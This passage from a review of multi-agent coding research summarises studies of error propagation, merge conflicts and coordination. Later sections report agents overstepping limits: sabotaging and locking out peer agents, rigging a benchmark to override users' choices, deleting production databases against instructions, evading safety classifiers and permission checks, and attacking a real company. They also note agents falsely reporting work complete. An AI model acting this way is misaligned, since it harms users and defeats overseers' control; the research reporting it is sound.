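Barrak credits the handoff protocol for the gains, but the most striking one probably came from something about the first prompt or the answer format. Claude scored 53.54 percent on the PythonIO questions when working alone, while a structured pipeline with Claude as planner reached 97.64 percent. The planner got only 3.94 percent of the questions wrong in the structured pipelines, so about 96 percent of its answers were right before any handoff, and the executor and critic can have added only a point or two.

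The all-GPT-4o chains show what a shared blind spot might look like. On PythonIO, GPT-4o was right as planner 88.98 percent of the time, averaged over two arrangements, and the all-GPT-4o chain also finished at 88.98 percent. On LogiQA, both figures were 71.38 percent. Two further passes by the same model produced no net gain on these two sets, but on AGIEval they raised accuracy from about 60 to 77 percent. When Claude and Gemini followed the GPT-4o planner instead, the chain did better on all three sets, reaching 91 percent on AGIEval. But Gemini alone did at least as well as that chain on every set, so the gain may come simply from having the strongest model answer last.

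Barrak reports a repair rate of 10.01 percent and a harm rate of 0.25 percent for Claude as executor, and 5.20 and 0.89 percent for GPT-4o as critic. These rates appear to be shares of all questions, which makes them the two sides of the inequality, (1 − q)r and qh. If they were shares of wrong and right inputs, like r and h above, the chain from GPT-4o through Claude to Gemini could hardly have risen from 60 to 91 percent. Repairs outnumbered harms for every model in both roles.

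The paper calls its second model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 4 in others, and some accuracy figures in the text differ from those in its tables. All the models are well behind those in current tools. The study is useful mainly for its method, because recording each stage's answer lets researchers check where a gain or loss came from.

### Predicting how far an error will travel

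Most handoffs in software contain plans, explanations and code, which can be partly right. An agent may pass on some of an error and correct the rest. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, developed a model of this process called REPA, which predicts the effect of an error on a whole team from measurements of the individual agents. It works as follows:

1. Run the team twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error.
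2. Have a separate language model compare the two runs at each agent. It scores how much the agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1, for each of four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source, and irrelevance.
3. For each agent, fit a matrix A that relates changes in the source material and in other agents' messages to the change in this agent's input. Fit a second matrix M that relates the change in its input to the change in its output.
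4. Multiply the matrices along each path through the workflow, and add the results where paths meet.

With only one kind of error, each matrix is a single number. If one agent passes on 50 percent of an error and the next passes on 40 percent of what it receives, 20 percent of the original error reaches the finished software. If a parallel path delivers another 10 percent, the total is 30 percent.

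Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models. They ranked the experimental conditions by how strongly the final answer responded to a planted error. The predicted and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final answer, which ignores the steps in between. The average error in the size of the predicted changes improved much less, from about 0.25 to 0.23. REPA is therefore better at ranking teams by vulnerability than at predicting how much an error will affect them.

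These results all come from question answering, not software, and a large change in the final text does not necessarily mean the task failed. The model also has no equivalent of the harm rate. REPA predicts no change in an agent's output if its input is the same in both runs, so it covers the spread of existing errors but not the new ones that agents introduce.

An error in material that every agent read lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the model, while the same kind of error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4. If teams of coding agents behave similarly, a mistake in the shared request or specification will do far more damage than one in a single agent's instructions, because no agent has a correct version to compare it with.

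### What happens when researchers plant errors?

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They deliberately made one agent faulty in each of six coding teams, including MetaGPT, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Without telling the other agents, they either rewrote the agent's role description so that it would make subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and put errors into a fifth of the lines.

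Coding was the most fragile of the four tasks Huang and colleagues tested. Scores fell by an average of 22.6 points in coding, compared with 9.9 in math, 5.4 in judging texts and 4.7 in translation. Team structure also mattered. Linear teams, which passed work down a line, lost 23.7 points, teams of equals lost 10.5, and hierarchical teams lost 5.5. Each of these averages comes from only two teams, and they are not quite comparable because one of the linear teams did only coding, the most fragile task, while both hierarchical teams did all four. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' advantage to the top agent seeing several versions of the same answer.

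Several of their findings concern which errors get through:

- Errors of meaning did more damage than errors of syntax. One team ran its code through a compiler, and syntax errors barely affected it.
- Spreading errors over more messages did more damage than putting more errors into one message. In three teams, scores went up when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40 to 60 percent, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections.
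- A misleading comment could hide an error. In one example an agent found a bug in a short function, but accepted the same code once it had a comment saying that the bug was fixed. All six teams could be fooled this way.
- Faults in the agent that gives instructions did more damage than faults in the agent that carries them out. MetaGPT solved 22.0 percent of the coding problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8 percent with a faulty engineer.

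Planted errors occasionally improved the code. One program for Fibonacci numbers already contained a bug, and the planted lines were so obviously wrong that a second agent asked for a correction. The first agent then fixed both the planted error and the original bug.

Huang and colleagues also told every agent to challenge what it received and added an inspector agent that reviewed and corrected all messages. In one coding team, a faulty agent had cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3 percent. The two checks together raised it to 75.0 percent, recovering 96.4 percent of the loss. Without a faulty agent, the same checks raised the team's score only from 76.2 to 76.8 percent, so they fixed almost none of its ordinary mistakes, and it still failed almost a quarter of the problems. Planted errors are evidently much easier to repair than a model's own errors, so a repair rate from a fault-injection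 study is likely to greatly overstate how many errors the same checks would fix in everyday work.

In a newer study, *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, cut or altered the messages between agents instead of damaging the agents themselves. They ran more than 29,000 trials on 100 tasks, some from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7 percent gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. When a message arrived with part of its content missing, the figure was 76.2 percent. An incomplete message looks normal, so the next agent carries on, whereas a lost message tends to stop the work.

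In the newer study, teams with an extra channel that carried an undamaged copy of the worker's findings straight to the final agent succeeded in 53.0 percent of the trials with a fault, compared with about 3 percent for both sequential and hierarchical teams. This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose hierarchical teams were the most resilient, but in both studies the resilient teams were those in which the final decision could draw on more than one source.

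The newer study's failure figures also depend partly on how it defined success. On some tasks, a run counted as successful only if the expected evidence had reached the final agent, so a team could give the right answer and still fail. This may help explain why, in teams with a second route, every SWE-bench run failed when the message lost part of its content, but only 3.1 percent failed when the content was altered.

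Natural failures are often silent too. In 52 percent of the failed steps in Zeng and colleagues' benchmark, the agent called the work complete in its final report and mentioned no failed check or missing feature. An agent receiving such a report at a handoff would have no reason to look for an error.

### Errors that stay in the code

Agents' messages disappear when a run ends, but their code stays in the repository, where other agents later build on it. Two studies from 2026 examined whether agents do worse when extending agent-written code than human-written code.

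In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a framework called CodeThread for this comparison. They took a benchmark issue, emptied the functions that the fix would have to change, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the result only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the issue. The agent then tried to solve the issue twice, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code.

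In 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), the agents did worse on agent-written code 12 times, by up to 13.1 points, and better three times. Their scores fell by an unweighted average of 3.8 points. The difference was larger for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), at 8.2 points, than for bug fixes, at 4.1.

All the inherited code had passed its tests, so Patel and colleagues looked for subtler causes in about 400 cases where the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points. Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors predicted which one it would be, while standard measures of code complexity did not. If the agent's version differed from the human one in these ways, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human code would stop with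 an error. Such differences usually stayed in place through the next change. But a model acting as judge traced the failing test to them in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, and most of the deficit remains unexplained.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses its own benchmark, SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, the agent started once from the developers' earlier code and once from its own. The researchers kept code that failed its tests. Each change began in a new session, so only the code carried over. Five coding systems, each run with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

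| Starting point for the agent's own history | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference in solving the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Agents were 5.6 percentage points less likely to solve the new task when they built on their own code than when they built on the developers' code. The gap was 14.0 points if the tests for earlier changes also had to pass. Almost all of the disadvantage came from cases where the agent's code already failed some of those earlier tests. Where the code passed them all, agents did about as well as they did with the developers' code. In those cases, excluding a few tasks that the earlier changes had already solved or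 that could not be checked, the difference was 2.7 points in favor of the agent's code (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

An error spread this way in one of the projects. The agent had to add a function that reads a set of code changes from a piece of text. It split the text into lines and lost the line endings. The tests would have caught this, but the agent could not see them. Its next task was to make another part of the program accept text. The same agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty line-splitting and failed.

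Earlier failures therefore explain most of the deficit in SWE-Maintain, but these failures are of several kinds. In 28 percent of the cases with failing tests, the agent had produced no valid change at the previous step, so the next attempt started without a feature that it might need. In another 26 percent, the code had missing or mismatched names, which may be partly because the tests were written around the developers' choices. When Pan and colleagues looked only at code that ran but behaved incorrectly, performance on the new task still fell, but by a smaller amount, 4.4 points.

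The 1.9 percent figure is close to a measured repair rate and is extremely low. With the corresponding harm rate of 43.4 percent (the share of sound starting points that ended with some test failing), the formula gives a limit of about 4 percent. A sequence of three changes is too short to show whether these rates would persist. The agents also weren't told to repair earlier failures and had no access to the tests that would have revealed them, so the low repair rate reflects their limited view of the failures more than their ability to fix them.

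The two studies still disagree about code that passes its tests, where CodeThread finds a deficit and SWE-Maintain finds none. Task size may be part of the reason, since the typical change in SWE-Maintain affected one file and 17 lines, while CodeThread included much larger changes and found its biggest losses in refactoring. CodeThread also made agents rewrite the functions that the next task would change, and SWE-Maintain used newer models.

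Code that passes the current tests can still cause failures later. In another SWE-Maintain project, an agent updated a scheduling program for a new version of Python by correcting only the lines that the task's tests used. The developers' own update defined the missing names for the whole file. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one, but later code relied on the developers' definitions, and 8 of 10 tests then failed on the agent's version.

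## Why do agents working in parallel misunderstand each other?

Two agents that work at the same time can break a program even if neither makes a mistake. Suppose a service keeps stock prices in a database. Agent A speeds it up by saving each price after the first lookup, and makes sure that changing a price also deletes the saved copy:

```python
saved = {}

def price_of(stock):
    if stock not in saved:
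        saved[stock] = database[stock]
    return saved[stock]

def set_price(stock, new_price):
    database[stock] = new_price
    saved.pop(stock, None)      # delete the saved copy
```

Agent B starts from the original code, which has no saved copies, and adds a way to change many prices at once:

```python
def set_many(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
```

Each change works alone. Version control compares lines of text, and the agents edited different lines, so the two changes merge without a conflict. The combined program can nevertheless return an old price:

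```python
price_of("ACME")            # 100, and A's code saves it
set_many({"ACME": 80})      # B's code changes only the database
price_of("ACME")            # still 100, but should be 80
```

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) uses a similar example to explain semantic conflicts. Agent A introduced a rule that any code that changes a price must also delete the saved copy of that price. Agent B could not follow the rule because it was not in B's version of the code. B's tests may not reveal the problem. After the merge, a test that changes a price and then reads it will pass, and only a test that also reads the price before changing it will fail.

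*AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict. In a textual conflict, version control cannot combine the changed lines. In a build conflict, the lines combine but the result does not compile. In a semantic conflict, the result compiles but behaves wrongly. A broader definition of semantic conflict includes build conflicts, which is useful because the boundary between the two depends on the programming language. If one agent renames a function that another agent calls, many languages report the error at compilation, but Python reports it only when the call runs.

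Agents can also disagree about how to store data. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same class, and one stored its fields as lists while the other used dictionaries. An automatic check found the disagreement, and a third agent then merged the two versions. It passed 30 of 31 tests when given the full specification, but only 2 when given just the list of conflicts. The list showed where the versions differed but not which one was right.

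### CooperBench

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Stanford and the software company SAP, is the best-known test of whether agents can avoid such conflicts. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task gives two agents different features to add to the same version of a library. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers checked that they are compatible. But the features usually affect the same code, and in 77.3 percent of the tasks the researchers' separate solutions conflict.

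Each agent works in its own copy of the code and sees only its own feature description. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt. When both have finished, the benchmark merges their changes and runs both features' tests, which the agents never see. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent gets both descriptions and adds both features.

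GPT-5 succeeded on 48 percent of the tasks alone and 28 percent as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 47 to 26 percent, and MiniMax-M2 dropped the most, from 36 to 14 percent. The two Qwen models dropped less but started much lower. The gap between working alone and working as a pair was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. In a small experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four.

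The comparison is slightly unfair to the pairs because a single agent reads both feature descriptions at the start, while each member of a pair has to learn about the other feature through chat. However, members of a team usually receive their work this way too, and the agents were free to send each other their full descriptions.

### Poor messages, broken commitments and wrong expectations

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why the pairs of agents did badly. They attributed 26 percent of the failures to poor communication, 32 percent to broken commitments and 42 percent to wrong expectations of the partner. The exact percentages mean little because the sample was small and choosing the cause of each failure took a lot of judgment.

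In one case, an agent trying to resolve a conflict asked its partner which of several approaches it preferred. The partner never answered, and both agents carried on without a decision. Many other conversations were mostly repetitive. Depending on the model, an agent repeatedly sent nearly the same status report in up to 37 percent of conversations.

It is harder to judge whether an agent kept a commitment. One agent promised to add two new parameters to a constructor, the function that sets up an object, and later reported that both were in place. The merged code had only one of them, and the tests failed when they used the other. The agent's partner was working in a separate copy of the code, so it could not check the claim. This judgment relies on the merged code, and in some such cases the merge may have dropped lines that the agent had written.

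Wrong expectations are the strangest of the three, because the agent has the information but acts as if it did not. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reprints an exchange in which agent A warned that agent B would cause a merge conflict by also adding A's "guid" type, a pattern that recognizes a kind of identifier. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's type. Stanford HAI presents this as something a human colleague would avoid for social reasons. B's plan may have had some logic, since two branches that add exactly the same lines merge cleanly. But B's version of the pattern left out the curly braces in A's, the merged code kept B's version, and A's tests failed.

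A merge without conflicts can also lose work. In another run, agent A added functions to a module while agent B rewrote a class in the same place. B predicted that the merge would combine their changes. The merge produced no conflicts, but A's functions were missing from the result. Khatua and colleagues put almost 30 percent of the failures in a category for incompatible designs like these.

Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, though they did not test this. Developers train models to distrust claims they cannot verify, which makes sense when a user might be lying, but an agent working in a separate copy of the code has to rely on its partner's claims.

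Specific agreements were rare, but the successful pairs tended to make them. In one pair, an agent offered two complete plans, each specifying who would add which class and who would edit the shared file, and its partner only had to choose one. Other pairs agreed on exact line numbers.

### Why did talking not help?

The agents spent up to 20 percent of their actions on messages, which reduced merge conflicts for most of the models. This did not raise the success rate because the benchmark tries to resolve conflicts itself. It first tries an ordinary merge. If the merged code does not pass, it tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and then it uses a small language model to clean up simple conflicts. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded with the ordinary merge and after all three steps.

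| Percent of tasks solved | Ordinary merge, no chat | Ordinary merge, chat | All steps, no chat | All steps, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| Average of five models | 8.6 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 17.1 |

With an ordinary merge, letting the agents chat raised GPT-5's score by 6.5 points. The advantage disappeared after the automatic repairs, so the conflicts that chat had prevented were mostly ones that simple software could fix. The remaining failures were in how the code behaved, and chat had not prevented those.

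The instructions probably contributed to these misunderstandings. The agents had to prevent merge conflicts by agreeing on exact files and line ranges, but they did not have to agree on what each function should accept and return. In the stock price example, the two agents could have divided the lines without overlap and still produced the same bug. Khatua and colleagues found that rewording the prompt brought only small improvements, but a prompt requiring agents to agree on how their code should behave would be a fairer test of whether communication can help.

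### Human pairs and newer models

In a revised version of their paper, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues added a comparison with people. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks while agents solved about three, so the tasks are possible for two workers who communicate only by message. The best models also failed on about half of the pairs of features that the agents could each build alone, so weak programming cannot be the main explanation. Khatua and colleagues also attribute some failures to agents' trouble using version control to coordinate while they work.

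Newer models show a similar gap. *Relic* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the pairs. A single agent solved 26, while two agents in a standard setup solved 13. Two agents working as peers in Relic's own system solved 28, which suggests that much of the loss comes from how the agents work together and can be avoided. Their lead of two over the single agent is too small to show that they were better.

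Letting agents see each other's code can create a new problem. The CooperBench software now offers a shared repository for this purpose. In a report on GPT-5.5, CooperBench (2026), the project that maintains the benchmark, describes pairs that repeatedly fetched each other's work until both had the same code, which contained only one of the two features. Each agent had its partner's changes but failed to combine them with its own. The project concludes that the agents have difficulty integrating the features, not writing them, much as Herbsleb and Grinter found with people at Lucent.

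### How often do semantic conflicts happen?

CooperBench cannot be used to answer this because its features were chosen as likely to conflict. STALE, a benchmark by Xia and colleagues, comes closer. It tests each change alone and then both together, and counts only the tests that fail just for the combination. Some of its tasks come from real project history, and the researchers constructed the rest.

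The real tasks came from the history of Django, a Python framework for websites. Each of the 417 pairs consisted of two merged pull requests that had changed at least one file in common and could start from the same version of the code. Agents did the two tasks in each pair without seeing each other's work. Only one of the 834 runs produced a semantic conflict.

Two grading errors had made the first results look much worse. Agents had sometimes edited the test files. The researchers had also tested each separate change only on its own tests, but the combined changes on both sets. If B's change alone broke one of A's tests, the failure appeared only in the combined run and looked like a conflict. Almost all the apparent conflicts disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' test edits and ran the same tests every time. Other studies that compare separate and combined changes could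 easily make the second error.

The rate in everyday parallel work is probably higher than one in 834. People had reviewed and merged both changes in every pair, and would have dropped or adjusted many that did not fit together. Xia and colleagues also excluded pairs whose changes conflicted textually, which are probably the more closely connected ones. The tests came from the original pull requests, so they check each feature and may miss unexpected interactions. Still, the result shows that two tasks can involve the same file and be unrelated, which should somewhat reassure teams that choose their parallel tasks carefully.

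In the constructed tasks, a script changed a real Django function by renaming it, adding a required argument or changing what it returned. GPT-5.5, unaware of the change, had to write new code that used the same function. Semantic conflicts occurred in 105 of 108 runs, or 97 percent. The result shows that such changes merge cleanly and each passes its own tests, so neither check gives any warning. The 97 percent doesn't measure how often these conflicts happen in practice, because the tasks were designed to make failure almost certain. It also isn't evidence of poor judgment by the agent, which had no way to find out about the change.

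When the agent received a message that accurately described the other change, 89 of the 108 runs (82 percent) succeeded. Most failures involved the new required argument, because the agent sometimes edited the shared function itself and caused a textual conflict. These conditions were nearly ideal, since the other change was finished and the description was complete. Agents that are still working can usually report only plans or half-finished code, and Xia and colleagues did not test such messages.

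*AgenticFlict* (2026) found textual conflicts in 27.67 percent of more than 107,000 real pull requests by coding agents, though it has no human pull requests for comparison yet. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) examined 577,045 pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time. Only 7.38 percent changed a file in common, and a third of those shared only documentation, settings and similar files.

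The other 92.6 percent are not necessarily safe. Subramanian and colleagues also examined 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, which suggests that two agents were doing the same job. Almost 80 percent of these pairs shared no files. None of these studies ran the combined code, so their results don't show how many semantic conflicts occurred. Counting those conflicts would require records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it, and nobody has published a collection of such records.

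### Requests from people who have not talked

Paired agents in CooperBench know that they have a partner. In a large company, though, two programmers may each give an agent a task without knowing about the other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents ParallACT, a benchmark for this situation with 155 pairs of requests.

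In 85 of the pairs, which the researchers call contradictory, both requests affect the same code and the obvious solutions are incompatible. For instance, one programmer wants a list sorted regardless of capitalization and another wants an option for descending order, so both agents replace the same line. A single solution can still satisfy both requests. In the other 70 pairs, which they call complementary, the two pieces of code have to work together, so the agents must choose the same names and data formats.

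The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers tested on 85 of the 155 pairs.

| Percent of pairs solved | Contradictory (50 pairs) | Complementary (35 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 |
| In parallel, told that the other exists | 26 | 60 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20 | 63 |
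| In parallel, with messages before each change | 22 | 71 |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56 | 83 |

Working in parallel lowered scores by 46 points on contradictory requests and 29 points on complementary ones. Scores for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also fell, from 60 to 19 percent on contradictory requests and from 72 to 53 percent on complementary ones. There were so few pairs that a single complementary pair is worth almost three points, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

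Better programming did not bring parallel agents up to the level of a single agent. When Mediratta and colleagues let the agents see the tests, a single agent solved 98 percent of the contradictory pairs of requests. Parallel agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved only 38 percent.

In 58 percent of the failures on contradictory requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed the combined tests. Nearly all of these runs also had a textual conflict, so in practice someone would notice. Failures on complementary requests are more dangerous, since in 53 percent of them the code merged cleanly and then failed because the agents had chosen different names, arguments or data formats.

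ParallACT's agents wrote better messages than those in CooperBench. Between 76 and 88 percent of their conversations, depending on the kind of request, were about the code that mattered, and most reached a concrete agreement. But the agents read only 21 to 23 percent of the messages before they began to edit, and left about a third unread. This was partly because they had to check for messages themselves, and did so mainly at the start and end of their work. Delivering messages automatically, as CooperBench does by putting each one into the recipient's next prompt, would avoid this particular problem.

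Agreements often failed too. Some pairs agreed on a correct design but produced conflicting code because the two agents used different variable names, quotation marks or import order. In other pairs, each agent left the merging to the other. These agents were mostly trying to keep their promises, so the failures differ from the broken commitments in CooperBench.

Letting agents exchange messages helped far more when each could also see the other's request. In 85 percent of the contradictory cases, the agents then decided who would write the disputed code. Runs with such a decision succeeded 61 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the rest. The difference may be partly because easier cases are also easier to divide. In 15 percent of the conversations, one agent did everything, which avoids the conflict but leaves the work undivided.

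When two agents worked one after the other, Mediratta and colleagues sometimes showed the second agent the history of the first one's edits. The second agent overwrote the first one's work in 30 percent of handoffs with the history, compared with 15 percent without it. Judging by the logs, an agent that saw a recent change seems to have compared it with its own request and mistaken it for a failed attempt at the same task. Without the history, it sometimes treated the same code as an existing part of the program and built on it.

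Like CooperBench, ParallACT uses pairs chosen because they need coordination, so its percentages apply only when such a conflict arises. Opus 4.8 is also older than Opus 5.5, so current tools may do somewhat better.

### Larger groups

The same trouble appears in larger groups whose members share a goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, with a shared repository and a discussion forum. The researchers measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and the amount of code sharing, meaning how far the typical agent worked in files that other agents had also written.

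With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. The agents worked in the same files and often made conflicting changes, which they then abandoned. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. The games were bad whichever model built them, so a high merge rate does not prove that the product is good.

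Anthropic advises users of its agent teams to have each agent work in separate files, which mainly prevents textual conflicts. If agents A and B in the stock price example had worked in different files, the program would still have returned the old price.

Agents that run on the same model and start with the same information also tend to make the same choices, a weakness that human teams mostly lack. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently created a branch (a separate line of changes in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". This tendency can hide a misunderstanding, since copies of one model may all misread a vague request in the same way.

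In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option. Only one agent knew each of the decisive facts, so the group could find the right answer only if its members shared what they knew and believed each other. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85 percent of the 400 trials, and groups of other models in only 17 to 36 percent. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time, so for most models discussion reinforced the mistake.

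Similar experiments with people have found that groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows. The decisions in Anthropic's test did not involve programming, but a coding team also depends on its members sharing what only they know. After agent A starts saving prices, only it knows about the new rule, and the other agents have to hear about it and change their plans.

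## When does an agent overstep, and when does nobody act?

Suppose agent B in the stock price example does hear about A's rule, then sees the combined program return an old price. B could rewrite A's code without asking, a unilateral action that might break something A needs. Or B could decide that saved prices are A's job and leave the bug alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others.

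Coding agents both overstep and fail to act. The obvious remedies conflict because an agent with more freedom to fix other agents' work can also do more damage to it.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's August 2026 report on its game-building agents also describes an experiment on overstepping. Anthropic ran three copies of the same model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth machine held a Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. Anthropic told each agent to migrate this backend to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. The agents had enough control over the shared machine to lock each other out. Anthropic watched each group for four hours and ran 120 episodes per model.

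The three migrations could not all succeed, so each agent's progress undid another's. All the models quickly took this for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage the others. They interfered with each other's programs and accounts, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force: one agent shut the others out, for example by revoking their access.
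- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when the time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* quotes Business Insider's figure that about 60 percent of episodes with these two models, the most combative of the six, ended in force. Dozens of their episodes were still unsettled after four hours, while most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two.

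The 98 percent figure measures only how the episodes ended. In some of the Mythos episodes, one agent locked out the others before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic counted these as truces. The agents often apologized, cleaned up their hostile code and asked for a human to step in. On a system with real customers, the damage from the first hour might matter more than the apology. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not always more cooperative, since they can also use force faster.

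The experiment is a stress test. Anthropic says something it saw in real use inspired the design, but doesn't describe the case. It is presumably rare for three people to give agents incompatible instructions and full control of the same running system, so the results are weak evidence of how often such conflicts occur. The contradictory requests in ParallACT are a milder and more realistic version of this conflict, because one solution could satisfy both programmers.

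### Does a truce count as success?

No outcome could have satisfied all three users. The best an agent could do was probably to stop, explain the conflict and let people choose the language. Many of the truces ended with agents asking a human to decide.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents chose the language themselves by holding a tournament to see which version of the backend performed best. The agents working in Go and TypeScript lost, handed the backend to the Rust agent and abandoned their users' instructions. In one episode, the Rust agent had looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust.

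The tournament was peaceful, but the agents still acted unilaterally, because the people it affected had not agreed to it. A user might want Go because the company's programmers know Go, and no speed test would reveal that. Two of the three users would have found that their agents had given up the job in a deal with the other agents. Anthropic's truce category covers both this ending and the one in which the agents wait for a person, so the 98 percent measures how often the fighting stopped. A separate count of the episodes in which a person got to choose would measure success better.

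An agent that never gives up its task may escalate, and one that gives it up too easily may go along with whatever its group is doing. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a commentary from the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that training against one of these failures can encourage the other. For example, training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may also make them hold more firmly to their current goal, so that people find them harder to correct.

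### Destructive steps in real projects

Most documented incidents from ordinary use involve a single agent. On April 24, 2026, an agent wiped the database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes rental management software. Most of what is known comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and that it did all the damage with a single call to the company's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

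The agent's login credentials did not match in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent then used an access token with broad permissions to delete the production database. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked.

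In a similar, earlier case, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025), relying on Lemkin's posts, reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was meant to prevent any change to live systems. In both cases the prohibition evidently did not stop the agent, which still had the access needed to violate it. A technical block, or a requirement for human approval of irreversible commands, would not have depended on the agent following instructions.

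A third incident may have been closer to an accident. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. Emptying a junction can delete the real folder's contents, so the agent may have had no indication of what it was deleting.

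An agent can also overstep without deleting anything. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent, also acting alone, that published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, to pressure him into accepting a pull request he had rejected.

There is little data on how often agents overstep. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, the model launched subagents with permission checks switched off, which shows how one agent's overstepping can spread to others. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored completions (single outputs of the model), and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. A long task can take hundreds of completions. If each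 had a 0.01 percent chance of such a step, about 1 percent of tasks with 100 completions would contain one. This is an upper estimate for the cases the monitoring caught, and it excludes any the monitoring missed.

In the best-known case with many agents, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated through channels nobody had intended them to use and attacked a real company, Hugging Face. According to Anderson, some reasoned that they should carry on because their peers were doing it, and there is no public evidence that any of them tried to stop the attack or report it. OpenAI believes that training models to work as subagents was partly responsible, because it taught them to defer to other agents. The case is a poor guide to how a team of coding agents behaves in normal use, because OpenAI had turned off its monitoring and was using models with weakened refusals.

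### A problem that belongs to nobody

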